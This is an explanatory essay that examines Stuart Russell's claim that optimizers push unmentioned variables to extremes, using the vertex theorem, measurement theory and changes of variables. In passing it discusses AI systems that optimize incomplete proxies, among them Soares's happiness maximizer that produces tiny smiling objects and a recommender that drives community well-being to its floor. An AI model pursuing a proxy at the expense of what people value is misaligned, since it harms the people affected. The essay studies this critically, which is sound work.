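# Why whether a variable counts as extreme depends on how the world is parameterized

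## The claim and the corner-solution argument behind it

Optimization is the mathematics of choosing the option that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, usually within limits. Economists use it to model firms and households, and engineers use it to design aircraft and run power grids. Researchers in AI safety, who study how capable machines could cause harm, use it to model a machine with a goal, which searches through its possible actions and picks the one that scores highest. This model raises an obvious worry about what happens to everything the goal leaves out.

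In November 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied on Edge.org to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk that treated fears of a machine takeover as a kind of religious mythology. In his reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell considered a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

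Russell calls a variable "unconstrained" when the objective does not depend on it, even if the variable is very tightly limited. This can mislead, because in textbooks an unconstrained problem is one with no limits on the choice. The philosopher Sven Neth avoids the confusion by calling these variables "unmentioned".

### Objectives, feasible sets and world states

Suppose a town council must decide what share x of its budget to spend on roads and what share y to spend on parks. The pair (x, y) is the *decision vector*, the list of numbers that the optimizer sets directly. Neither share can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. The points that satisfy all these constraints form the *feasible set*. The *objective* is the function that the optimizer maximizes, say the money spent on roads. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*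 that the constraints determine which points are candidates and the objective ranks them.

A *world state* is a complete way things could be, independent of the numbers used to describe it. A *variable* is a function that assigns a number to each world state, such as the temperature at noon, the number of potholes or the spending on parks. A *parameterization* is a set of variables whose values together determine a single world state.

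A state of the world is different from a list of numbers that describes it, and many lists can describe the same state. Textbooks tend to treat the two as the same, which is harmless for most purposes. *Reasoning with Constraints*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, first introduces optimization as the search for a best possible world, then formally defines the objective as a function of "total assignments", which give every variable a value.

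The council's treasurer, for instance, might keep the books by total spending, x + y, and by the gap between roads and parks, x − y. A budget with 0.7 for roads and 0.2 for parks then appears as a total of 0.9 and a gap of 0.5. The treasurer can recover the original figures, since half the sum of the total and the gap is 0.7 and half their difference is 0.2. This is a *change of variables*, and it leaves the roads and parks as they were. Lee makes the same point about vectors, which stay the same when a different choice of reference directions changes their coordinates.

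### A case that fits the claim

The smallest example in Russell's favour has two variables, one of them unmentioned. Maximize x, subject to

x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The feasible set is a filled triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since x is at most 1 − y and y cannot be negative, x is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when y is 0. The only optimum is therefore (1, 0), where y is at the bottom of its range from 0 to 1.

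Parks lose all their funding because they share a budget with roads, not because the objective penalizes them. As long as any money is going to parks, moving a little of it to roads raises x, so the optimizer keeps moving money until parks get nothing.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a version with a curved limit instead of a straight one. Let x stand for happiness and y for beauty, let the true value of a state be x + y, and let the feasible states be those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither variable below zero. The best state has both variables at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Suppose the optimizer instead maximizes a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what people value, and the proxy is x alone. It ends at roughly x = 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value is only 4.25. If the world began at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, the optimization makes it worse. Neth cites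 Russell's sentence as the intuition behind such results, which include a general theorem on proxies whose features are subject to a shared constraint.

### Why optima sit at corners

The optimum in the triangle is a corner, and corner optima follow from the structure of a large class of problems called *linear programs*. A linear program has an objective of the form c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, where the c's are fixed numbers, and its constraints are linear equations or inequalities. If the feasible set is bounded, it is a *polytope*, which is a polygon in two dimensions, a flat-sided solid in three, and the equivalent shape in higher dimensions. A *vertex*, or corner, of a polytope is a point that does not lie strictly between any two other points of the polytope.

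In *Linear programming*, Morrison states the theorem that every linear program with a nonempty, bounded feasible set has an optimal solution at a vertex. The theorem is not in doubt. In June 2026, several AI provers proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

An *interior* point has feasible points all around it. Unless the objective is constant, it increases in some direction, and from an interior point there is room for a small step in that direction. So every optimum lies on the boundary.

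The step from the boundary to a vertex relies on the fact that every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, which Gleich (2025) uses in his proof in *The Geometry of Simplex Method for Linear Programs*. Because the objective is linear, its value at any point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so at least one vertex does at least as well as the point. In the triangle, the budget (0.5, 0.3) is an average of the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the objective is x, its values at the corners are 0, 1 and 0, so its value at the budget is 0.5, lower than at the corner (1, 0).

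### From linear programs to goals in general

Robots and companies do not usually face linear programs, but *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly extends the theorem's conclusion to goals of every kind. Soares was criticizing Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognize happiness in faces, voices and posture, and then build a powerful one to bring about as much recognized happiness as possible.

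Soares imagines the outcomes open to the powerful system as points in a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all of human history falls in one small region of that space, where the objects are people, about two metres tall, who matter morally. The highest counts lie elsewhere, because small objects take fewer resources to make in bulk, and the smallest thing that can imitate a smile has little moral worth. Hibbard's goal depends only on the count, so an optimizer that pursues it will accept whatever size and moral worth allow a higher count.

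To generalize, Soares cites the vertex theorem and then writes that "for intuitively similar reasons" the best solution to a goal tends to lie on a vertex, edge or face of the space of possibilities. Russell's sentence follows as support. This is the corner-solution argument, and with its steps written out it runs:

1. The world is described by n variables.
2. The objective mentions only k of them, with k smaller than n.
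3. The optimum lies at a corner of the feasible set.
4. At a corner, the unmentioned variables take extreme values.
5. Extreme values of things people care about are bad.

The conclusion is that a powerful optimizer with an incomplete objective will tend to cause bad outcomes. Neither Russell nor Soares states the argument in quite this form, and both hedge it (Russell with "often", Soares with "tends"). The hedges are needed because premises 3 to 5 can each fail even when the choice of variables stays fixed.

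The theorem covers premise 3 only for linear problems. Lee gives a one-variable example with a curved objective, which is to minimize (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, on the boundary. If the limit is 3 instead, the solution is x = 2, because the objective's best point is now inside the feasible set. Which version a real-world goal resembles depends on whether more of the mentioned quantity is always better and whether the limits are reached before the goal is satisfied.

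Even for linear problems, the theorem guarantees only that *some* optimum is a vertex. If the council's triangle is replaced with a square in which roads and parks have separate budgets, x and y, each between 0 and 1, maximizing x fixes x at 1 but leaves y open, so a whole side of the square is optimal. The value of y then depends on the search method. In the online discussion of a draft of Soares's report, *The Value Learning Problem*, one reader pointed out that the simplex algorithm, which moves from vertex to vertex, returns a corner, while interior-point algorithms, which approach through the middle of the feasible set, return the centre of the optimal face. On the square, simplex would put the parks budget at 0 or 1, and an interior-point method would put it at one half. Another reader objected that lying somewhere on a face is a much weaker property than being at a vertex, which seems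 right, since a point on a face may have most of its variables nowhere near a limit.

Premise 4 seems plausible largely because of the examples. At all three corners of the triangle, both x and y are at 0 or 1, the ends of their ranges. *LP Formulation and Geometry* gives an equivalent definition of a vertex that helps explain the premise's appeal. With n variables, a vertex is a feasible point at which n independent constraints bind, that is, hold with no slack. If the only constraints are a floor and a ceiling for each variable, n independent constraints can bind only when every variable is at its floor or ceiling, so premise 4 is true. When constraints tie several variables together, the premise needs a separate argument.

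Premise 5 also depends on what the variable is. The same optimum, y = 0, is a loss to anyone who likes parks if y is spending on parks, but a benefit if y is the share of the budget lost to fraud. Neth's example has a milder version of this problem. If the world had started at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, optimizing the proxy would have raised the true value to 4.25 even with beauty at its minimum, though that is still far below the value of the best available state.

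In the triangle, the optimizer chooses the outcome directly by picking a point. A commenter on *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online essay on artificial general intelligence that criticizes Russell's claim, called the claim a straightforward result of optimization theory. The essayist replied that textbook methods assume the optimizer can set x to any value, regardless of its previous value, whereas an agent in the world cannot reach every state from its current one. The essayist's example was that an Earth inside a black hole cannot be brought back. The feasible set in premise 3 may therefore be a set of decision vectors or a set of world states, and a corner of one need not be a corner of the other.

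All of these difficulties arise within a single description of the world, and better assumptions about goals and limits might fix them. Changing the description raises a different difficulty. The premises refer to the number of variables, which variables appear in the objective, corners, and extreme values ("extreme" has several senses). The treasurer, who records the total and the gap, is describing the same budgets as the council, and the best choice among them is the same. It remains to check which of the five premises still mean the same thing in the treasurer's books.

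## Four meanings of "extreme value"

Premise 3 of the corner-solution argument is about a whole state, the optimum, while premise 4 is about single variables. The word "extreme" makes it easy to slide from one to the other. Mathematicians call the vertices of a set its *extreme points*, so a reader who learns that the optimum is an extreme point will naturally expect to find extreme values there. Russell does not define the word, and at least four meanings fit his sentence:

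- (a) A variable is at an *end of its range* if no feasible point gives it a larger value, or if none gives it a smaller one.
- (b) A state is a *boundary point* of the feasible set if there are infeasible points arbitrarily close to it. Every other feasible state is interior.
- (c) A state is a *vertex* if the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the state does not lie strictly between two other points of the set.
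- (d) A variable has a *runaway value* if it is very large, or very close to a limit that it may never reach.

No number is very large in itself, so the exact version of (d) concerns a series of better and better states. Along the series, the variable either passes every bound or approaches a value that it never takes at any feasible state.

A single variable can be at an end of its range or have a runaway value, but only a whole state can be a boundary point or a vertex. Spending on parks, for example, is one variable, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is a vertex.

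The meanings are only loosely related. A state with a variable at an end of its range is on the boundary, because pushing that variable alone slightly further leads out of the feasible set. A vertex is also on the boundary, because every interior point lies between two other feasible points and a vertex does not. But a boundary point need not be a vertex or have any variable at an end of its range. On the square where x and y each run from 0 to 1, the point (1, 0.5) is on the boundary and has x at the top of its range, but it is not a vertex because it lies halfway between two corners.

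"Extreme" can also mean "unusual". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, reads the word this way and questions whether Russell's sentence is obviously true. This reading needs a standard of what is usual, which none of the four definitions supplies.

### The diamond and the disc

Suppose the town council is revising last year's budget. Let x be the change in spending on roads and y the change in spending on parks, in millions, with negative numbers for cuts. The staff can only carry out so many changes, up or down, so the council requires

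|x| + |y| ≤ 1.

The feasible set is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the objective is x, what happens to parks?

Maximizing x on the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 gives a single optimum at (1, 0), because x can be at most 1 − |y|, which equals 1 only when y is 0. This point is a vertex because every other feasible point has x below 1, so (1, 0) cannot lie between two of them. But y, which is not in the objective, ranges from −1 to 1 on the diamond, and its value at the optimum is exactly in the middle of that range.

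In the budget triangle of the original example, every cut to parks freed money for roads. Here, either cutting or increasing parks uses up some of the staff's limited capacity, so x has the most room when y stays where it is.

Defining a vertex by its binding constraints leads to the same conclusion. The diamond is the set of points that satisfy four linear inequalities: x + y ≤ 1, x − y ≤ 1, −x + y ≤ 1 and −x − y ≤ 1. At (1, 0), the first two hold with equality, which is enough for a vertex in two dimensions. Neither of them limits y alone, but together they force y to be 0 when x is 1. This puts y at a limit only in the sense that its range at x = 1 is a single value, and by that standard any variable with a fixed value would be extreme.

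The contrast with box-shaped sets grows with the number of variables. With ten variables, the set |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| ≤ 1 has 20 vertices. At each vertex, one variable is at an end of its range and the other nine are in the middle of theirs. The cube in which every variable runs independently from −1 to 1 has 1,024 vertices, and at each one all ten variables are at an end of their range. Knowing that the optimum is a vertex does not tell us which of these sets the problem resembles.

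On the cube, maximizing x₁ leaves the other nine variables free, so a whole face is optimal. Interior-point methods tend to choose the centre of the optimal face. *Degeneracy in interior point methods*, by Güler and colleagues, confirms this, as does an official comment on *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, a support page from the software company Gurobi. The centre of the cube's face has x₁ at 1 and every other variable at 0, which is also the answer on the diamond.

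The disc x² + y² ≤ 1 gives the same result, though it has no flat sides. Maximizing x leads to (1, 0), where y is in the middle of its range from −1 to 1. The disc has no corners in the ordinary sense, but *LP Formulation and Geometry* points out that every point on its edge is an extreme point, because no line segment between two other points of the disc passes through it. Every edge point is therefore a vertex in sense (c), yet most of these vertices have neither variable at an end of its range. For example, the point (0.6, 0.8) is the optimum when the objective is to maximize 3x + 4y, and both of its coordinates are less than 1.

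The diamond and the disc are symmetrical, and it would be reasonable to suspect that the symmetry is responsible. A worked example in *LP Formulation and Geometry* has none. Writing x for the variable in the objective and y for the other, the problem is to maximize x subject to

x − y ≤ 1, x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The optimum is the vertex (1.5, 0.5). On this feasible set y ranges from 0 to 2, so its optimal value is a quarter of the way along that range. In the council example, the budget is 2 million, and roads may get at most 1 million more than parks. A council that cares only about roads still gives half a million to parks, because that raises the limit on road spending.

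### What the theorems establish

The small-step argument showing that the optima of linear programs lie on the boundary extends to many other smooth objectives. A *stationary point* is one where the objective's slope is zero in every direction, as at the top of a hill. *Convex Sets*, from the same course notes as *LP Formulation and Geometry*, contains the standard proof that a local optimum in the interior of the feasible set must be stationary. So if a smooth objective has no stationary point in the interior, all its maxima, if it has any, are on the boundary.

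That conclusion concerns only (b). *Fundamentals of Algorithms for Nonlinear Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter, has an example in which only (b) holds. The task is to find the feasible point closest to (2, 0.5), subject to x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1/(x + 1) − 1/4. The target is infeasible, since at x = 2 the limit on y is only about 0.083. The closest feasible point is roughly (1.953, 0.089), on the curved part of the boundary. There x is about two thirds of the way along its range from 0 to 3, and y is about an eighth of the way along its range from 0 to 0.75. The term "vertex" does not apply, because the curve bends inward and the set is not convex.

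When the objective is linear and the feasible set is a polytope, a stronger result holds, that at least one optimum is a vertex. The averaging argument behind this theorem also works for maximizing convex objectives such as x², whose value at a weighted average of points is never more than the same average of their values. But being a vertex is a property of the whole state. The only variable certain to be at an end of its range is one that is itself the objective. Maximizing x puts x at the top of its range by definition, but whether y is also at an end of its range depends on the shape of the feasible set.

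Other objectives have their maximum well inside the set. *Optimization and constraint* gives the example of cutting equal squares from the corners of a 20-by-30-inch sheet of cardboard and folding up the sides to make an open box. If x is the side of each square in inches, the volume is x(20 − 2x)(30 − 2x), and x can be anything from 0 to 10. The volume is zero at both ends of that range, because the box has no height when x is 0 and no width when x is 10. The largest volume, about 1,056 cubic inches, comes from a cut of 3.92 inches.

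The clearest examples of such objectives are *strictly concave* ones. Their graphs curve downward everywhere, so they have at most one peak. If that peak is in the interior of the feasible set, it is the optimum.

An objective that does not mention y is flat in the y direction, so it cannot be strictly concave in x and y together. Suppose the council wants the change in roads spending to be as close as possible to 0.2, and maximizes −(x − 0.2)² on the diamond. Every point with x = 0.2 is optimal, and y can be anything from −0.8 to 0.8, so the council has no reason to push y to either limit. It would have a reason to move an unmentioned variable only if some constraint prevented a better score and moving that variable loosened the constraint.

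### Limits that are never reached

A runaway value is different from an end of a range, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like going as far as possible. A variable can reach an end of its range without having a remarkable value. If a thermostat can keep a room anywhere between 20 and 21 degrees, 21 is an end of the range, but few people would call it extreme. And a variable that can grow without limit has no upper end to its range, however large it becomes.

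*Convex Sets* gives two simple problems with no optimum. Minimizing −x over all x ≥ 0 has no solution because a larger x always gives a lower value. Minimizing e^(−x) over all real numbers has no solution because the objective gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. Neither can happen when the feasible set is nonempty, bounded and contains its whole boundary, because a continuous objective always has an optimum on such a set, by a theorem of Weierstrass.

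Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows both kinds of runaway value at once if beauty, y, can go below zero. The remaining constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Because 2^y is always positive, happiness, x, can get ever closer to about 4.32 but never reach it. With beauty at 0, happiness can be 4.25. Lowering beauty to −10 raises happiness by about 0.07, to within a ten-thousandth of its limit, while the true value, x + y, drops from 4.25 to about −5.68. Each further reduction in beauty by the same amount adds less happiness than the last, but it always adds some, so the optimizer never reaches an optimum.

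*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a state is a list of attributes that people value, and more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a floor, and increasing any attribute uses up more of a single shared limit. A robot receives a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. Suppose that, for every level of true value, the states that satisfy the shared limit and reach at least that level form a bounded set that contains its boundary. Then, for any given level, optimizing the proxy eventually brings the true value to that level or below, provided that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. Neth's example meets the condition because neither variable can exceed 4.32, so neither can be arbitrarily low in a state with a given total.

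### When unmentioned variables do go to an end

With the floors in place, the same model yields a version of premise 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. Their proof generalizes the council's reasoning about roads and parks, replacing the budget with the shared limit. They call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may even be optimal.

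The proof works even if the limits are curved and have no corners, but it assumes that lowering an unmentioned attribute always makes room for the others. This is true in the budget triangle, where parks end up with nothing. It fails on the diamond once y reaches zero, because lowering y further tightens the limit again. It also fails in the example where parks spending permits roads spending. Premise 4 is therefore a further assumption about the feasible set. It does not follow from the optimum being a vertex, and it can fail even without a change of variables.

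An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how much can depend on the floor. A recommender system, which chooses what people see in a feed, affects four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If the proxy is ad revenue plus engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when those two are each about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at 0, the bottom of their range. The true value is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if each attribute were 5.

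A feed can also harm a community, so suppose each attribute can go as low as −10. The theorem no longer applies, because the squares grow again below zero. The optimum is unchanged, with a true value of 14.1, and the best available value is still 20, so people lose exactly as much as before. But diversity and well-being are now in the middle of their range.

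## What a change of variables preserves

A change of variables keeps the same set of feasible states and changes only the numbers that describe them. Lowering the floor in the recommender example was different, because it let a community end up worse off than was possible before. If a state is extreme before a change of variables and ordinary after it, its extremeness came from the numbers used to describe it.

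A change of variables preserves which states are best. The objective scores world states, and a list of numbers gets the score of the state it describes, so a list has the highest score exactly when its state does. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024) prove this in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* for every parameterization that covers the whole feasible set, even if several lists describe the same state. In the council's original triangle, the best budget spends everything on roads. The treasurer, who records the total u = x + y and the gap v = x − y, finds the same budget at u = 1 and v = 1. To do so, the treasurer has to rewrite the objective, spending on roads, as (u + v)/2. Maximizing u instead would be a different goal.

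Local optima, the states that no nearby feasible state beats, are preserved less reliably, because a parameterization can change which states count as nearby. Levin and colleagues give the example of a curve in the plane that crosses itself once, which they describe by a curve in three dimensions that follows the same path without crossing. A search along the three-dimensional curve can stop at the crossing because neither direction on its strand improves the score, even though the other strand through the same state offers an improvement. They point out that neural networks have the same problem. Training adjusts a network's weights, and a setting of the weights can be a local optimum even if the function the network computes is not a local optimum among functions. A change of variables that is continuous in both directions cannot cause this, since it keeps nearby states together.

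### A test from measurement theory

Measurement theory, the study of what justifies assigning numbers to things, offers a way to distinguish facts about the world from facts about the numbering. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) gave the example "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶," which is neither true nor false until someone names a unit. But "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" is true in grams, pounds and every other unit. Suppes proposed that a numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale.

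Which changes are admissible depends on how much of the numbering was arbitrary to begin with. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, set out the main cases:

- A count of people in a room is on an *absolute scale*, which admits no change at all.
- Mass is on a *ratio scale*. The unit is arbitrary, so multiplying every mass by the same positive number is admissible.
- Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is on an *interval scale*. The zero is arbitrary as well, so adding a constant is also admissible.
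- The hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by which mineral scratches which, is on an *ordinal scale*. Any change that respects the order is admissible.

Suppose today's high is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. A claim about the ratio of two temperatures can therefore be true in one unit and false in the other, so it is not meaningful on an interval scale. The ratio of two temperature differences is the same in both units, because subtraction removes the arbitrary zero and division removes the arbitrary unit. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes a 1985 passage by Roberts in which a man says that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo. His claim is meaningful because it is false on every scale of weight.

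A variable at its maximum stays at its maximum under any increasing change of scale, even if the scale is only ordinal. Suppes and Zinnes also allow changes that reverse the order, and attribute the usual preference for one direction to custom. A reversal turns a maximum into a minimum, but the variable is still at an end of its range.

Whether a change of variables preserves "near the maximum" depends on what "near" means. If it means "in the top tenth of the range", the statement compares two differences, so its truth is preserved on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one. If it means "within one unit of the top", its truth can change with the unit. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, observes that any unambiguous statement whose truth depends on the scale can be rewritten so that it doesn't, by making explicit the constants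 that vary with the scale. For instance, "within one degree Celsius of the maximum" becomes "within 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit of the maximum". This works, but it requires a standard of nearness that comes from outside the range.

"Twice as large" only makes sense on a ratio scale. Spending on parks has one, because zero spending is zero in any currency. The *change* in parks spending, the variable y on the diamond, depends on the year of comparison. Rises of 0.2 and 0.4 million over last year might be rises of 1.2 and 1.4 million over the year before, and then the larger is no longer twice the smaller.

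The scale types deal with one variable at a time, whereas the treasurer mixes two. Suppes and Zinnes discuss mixing briefly in a footnote, where they concede that their test may be necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient. They suggest that in mechanics, a meaningful statement should also keep its truth value for an observer moving at constant speed. That observer's position coordinate is the old position minus speed times time, so it mixes position with time. The test alone cannot settle which changes to admit, and Russell does not specify them in his sentence. Each meaning of "extreme" therefore has to be tested against each kind of change.

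### Rescaling each variable separately

The mildest change of variables gives each variable a new unit and a new zero. This stretches and shifts the feasible set along its axes but doesn't affect whether a variable is extreme, in any sense of the word. For example, a variable a quarter of the way along its range stays a quarter of the way along.

A stronger change replaces each variable with a continuous increasing function of itself. This preserves the ends of each range but can change how close other values are to them. For example, every increase of 10 decibels multiplies a sound's intensity by ten. If a machine can make any sound from 0 to 120 decibels, the loudest sound is at the top of the range on both scales. But a 60-decibel sound is in the middle of the decibel range and almost at the bottom of the intensity range, at a millionth of the maximum.

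The function has to be continuous, because a jump creates new edges. Suppose x runs from −1 to 1 and we add 1 to every value from 0 upward. This preserves the order, so an ordinal scale permits it. But the state that had x = 0 now has the number 1, and no state has a number just below 1, so an interior point has become a boundary point.

A continuous rescaling can turn a vertex into a point that is not a vertex. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither below zero. Let H = 2^x and B = 2^y. The constraint becomes H + B ≤ 20, with H and B at least 1, so the curved set becomes a triangle like the council's. The state with the highest true value has x and y both at about 3.32. In Neth's variables it is a vertex, because the boundary curves outward there. In the new variables it is (10, 10), the midpoint of the straight side from (1, 19) to (19, 1), so it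 is not a vertex.

The rescaling also changes which theorems apply. Maximizing happiness is the same as maximizing H, since happiness rises with H. On the triangle this is a linear program, so the vertex theorem applies. In Neth's variables the limit is curved, so the problem is not a linear program, even though the states, the goal and the best choice are the same.

### Mixing variables

On the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, the council that cares only about roads ends at (1, 0), with parks spending in the middle of its range. Suppose the treasurer describes the same changes by u = x + y and v = x − y. The larger of |u| and |v| always equals |x| + |y|, so the feasible set becomes the square on which u and v each run from −1 to 1. The optimum (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), so both new variables are at the top of their ranges even though parks spending is unchanged.

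The optimum is still a vertex, because a linear change of variables preserves weighted averages. A point halfway between two budgets stays halfway between them, and a point that lies between no two others still lies between none. But being a vertex does not determine which variables are at an end of their range, or how many. Another bookkeeper might record y and w = 3y − x, from which x can be recovered as 3y − w. At the optimum, y is 0 on a range from −1 to 1, and w is −1 on a range from −3 to 3, so neither is at an end. The same state of the world has one variable at an end in the council's books, two in the treasurer's and none in this bookkeeper's, though all three descriptions are linear.

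This also happens with polytopes other than the diamond. At any vertex of a polytope with n variables, n independent constraints bind. If we use the left-hand sides of those constraints as new variables, each is at an end of its range at that vertex. If the polytope has at least two dimensions and has interior points, we can also choose linear variables so that none is at an end of its range there. So premise 4 of the corner-solution argument, that unmentioned variables take extreme values at a corner, is neither true nor false until someone specifies the variables.

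No linear change of variables can put a variable at an end of its range at an interior state. From an interior state you can move in every direction, so you can raise or lower any non-constant linear combination of the variables. At a boundary point of a convex set, some non-constant linear variable is always at an end of its range. For example, at the point (0.6, 0.8) on the disc, neither x nor y is at its limit, but 0.6x + 0.8y is 1, its largest value on the disc. So a state in a convex set is on the boundary exactly when at least one non-constant linear variable is at an end of its range there.

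### Bending the feasible set

Continuous changes with continuous inverses can alter a shape much more than linear ones can. One such change turns the treasurer's square into a disc by sliding each point along the line that joins it to the centre. It multiplies both of the point's coordinates by the larger of |u| and |v|, then divides them by √(u² + v²), and it leaves the centre where it is. The point (1, 0) doesn't move, and the corner (1, 1) moves in to about (0.71, 0.71), where the edge is as smooth as anywhere else on the disc.

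Reversing the same change removes a vertex in the strict sense. The point (0.6, 0.8) is a vertex of the disc, but it moves to (0.75, 1), which is on a flat side of the square. If we change the square into the disc, rotate the disc by 45 degrees, and change it back, every corner of the original square moves to the middle of a side. If such changes are allowed, a corner is no different from any other point on the edge.

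If a change of variables and its inverse are both smooth, the change is approximately linear at close range, so a kink in the boundary remains a kink even when the sides that meet there bend. The square-to-disc change can remove the square's corners because it is not smooth along the diagonals.

Every continuous invertible change of variables preserves the boundary of the feasible region. This follows from *invariance of domain*, a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912. A region is *open* if each of its points is surrounded on all sides by other points of the region. Brouwer proved that a continuous function from an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image if it never sends two points to the same place. An interior state has a small ball of feasible points around it. The change of variables turns this ball into an open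 region of feasible points, so the state remains interior. The same reasoning applied to the inverse shows that no boundary point can become interior.

The theorem also implies that a continuous invertible change of variables preserves the number of variables. It cannot turn a solid region of the plane into a stretch of the line or a solid region of space. A discontinuous change can alter the number of variables. For example, interleaving the decimal digits of the two spending shares encodes a budget as one number, so 0.70 for roads and 0.20 for parks becomes 0.7200. That number identifies the budget, but nearly identical budgets can have very different codes, so the encoding preserves none of the geometry.

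The boundary result holds up better under a change of variables than the other results about where optima lie. It states that if a smooth objective has no stationary point in the interior, its maxima are on the boundary. A change of variables can make that condition fail, but the maxima stay on the boundary. Levin and colleagues use the cube function to make a related point. Put x = w³, with x between −1 and 1. The objective x has slope 1 everywhere as a function of x, but as a function of w it is w³, which has a stationary point at w = 0, so the theorem no longer applies. The maximum is still on the boundary because the theorem applies in x, and the condition only has to hold in one of the two descriptions.

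### Two ways to lose the boundary

Brouwer's theorem requires an invertible change, and it requires the same number of variables before and after. Useful parameterizations break both requirements.

The simplest many-to-one example is x = z². The values x ≥ 0 form a half-line with a boundary point at 0, but z runs over the whole line, which has no boundary, and x = 0 corresponds to the interior point z = 0. Levin and colleagues use this squaring trick to parameterize a disc by a sphere. They give each point (x, y) of the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 a third coordinate z with z² = 1 − x² − y². The points (x, y, z) form a sphere, and dropping z leads back to the disc. Every interior point of the disc has two counterparts, one on the upper half of the sphere and one on the lower. The edge of the disc corresponds to the equator, whose points are like any others on the sphere. According to the paper, others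 have used this parameterization to solve problems on a ball with software designed for a sphere.

The trick works even on the council's triangle, the example that fits Russell's claim best. Let s be the unspent share, so that x + y + s = 1, and write x = a², y = b² and s = c². Then a² + b² + c² = 1, which is again a sphere. At the optimum, where parks lose all their funding, b is 0, the middle of its range from −1 to 1.

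This is less damaging than it looks, because a variable, in the sense used here, assigns a single number to each world state, and b does not. A parks share of 0.25 corresponds to both b = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Under that definition, we can reject b and keep x and y, in which the triangle still has its boundary. But an optimizer could still work by setting a, b and c, and this would affect its search. If the council's goal were parks instead of roads, the objective would be b², whose slope is zero at b = 0. A method that only follows slopes would never leave a budget with nothing for parks if it started there. In the original variables, the slope at that budget is 1.

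The boundary also depends on the surrounding space. Suppose the council keeps x and y and adds the unspent share s as a third variable. The feasible budgets now form a flat triangle in three-dimensional space. Spending a penny more on roads, with parks and savings unchanged, violates x + y + s = 1, so *every* budget is now a boundary point, including those that were interior before, even though the budgets themselves haven't changed. Money, energy and other conserved quantities impose equations of this kind, and wherever one holds, the optimum lies on the boundary, but so does every other feasible state.

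The standard repair for flat sets is to use the *relative interior*, which is defined in course notes from Seoul National University's *Convex Optimization*. The *affine hull* of a set is the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that contains it. A point of the set is in the relative interior if all sufficiently close points of the affine hull also belong to the set. The council's triangle lies in a plane, and within that plane its boundary is still its three sides.

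Relative interior does not suit curved sets. The notes point out that the affine hull of a circle is the whole two-dimensional plane, though the circle itself is one-dimensional in the usual sense. The circle therefore has no relative interior, and every point on it counts as an edge point, even though a circle has no ends. For curved surfaces, mathematicians instead define the edge using patches of the surface itself. A point is interior if a patch around it can be flattened continuously and invertibly into an open disc. It is on the edge if the patch can be flattened in the same way into half a disc, with the point on the straight side. Invariance of domain ensures that no point is both. The rim of a bowl is its edge in this sense, whatever coordinates describe the room.

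### Infinite in one variable, ordinary in another

A change of variables can turn a value that goes to plus or minus infinity into one that approaches a finite limit without reaching it, and the reverse. For example, statisticians describe the spread of data by a standard deviation σ, which has to be positive. If a model fits its data perfectly, shrinking σ toward 0 can keep raising the model's score. As σ goes from 1 to 0.001 to 0.000001, its natural logarithm goes from 0 to about −6.9 to about −13.8, and it continues toward minus infinity.

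In the manual for Stan, a program that fits statistical models, *Writing Models for Optimization* says that declaring σ without the constraint that it be positive can be much more efficient, because the optimizer can then get close to 0 easily. *Constraint Transforms* explains that when a constraint is declared, Stan converts the constrained parameter into one that ranges over all real numbers. This does not conflict with Brouwer's theorem, because if σ must be positive, 0 is not a feasible value and there was no boundary point there to preserve.

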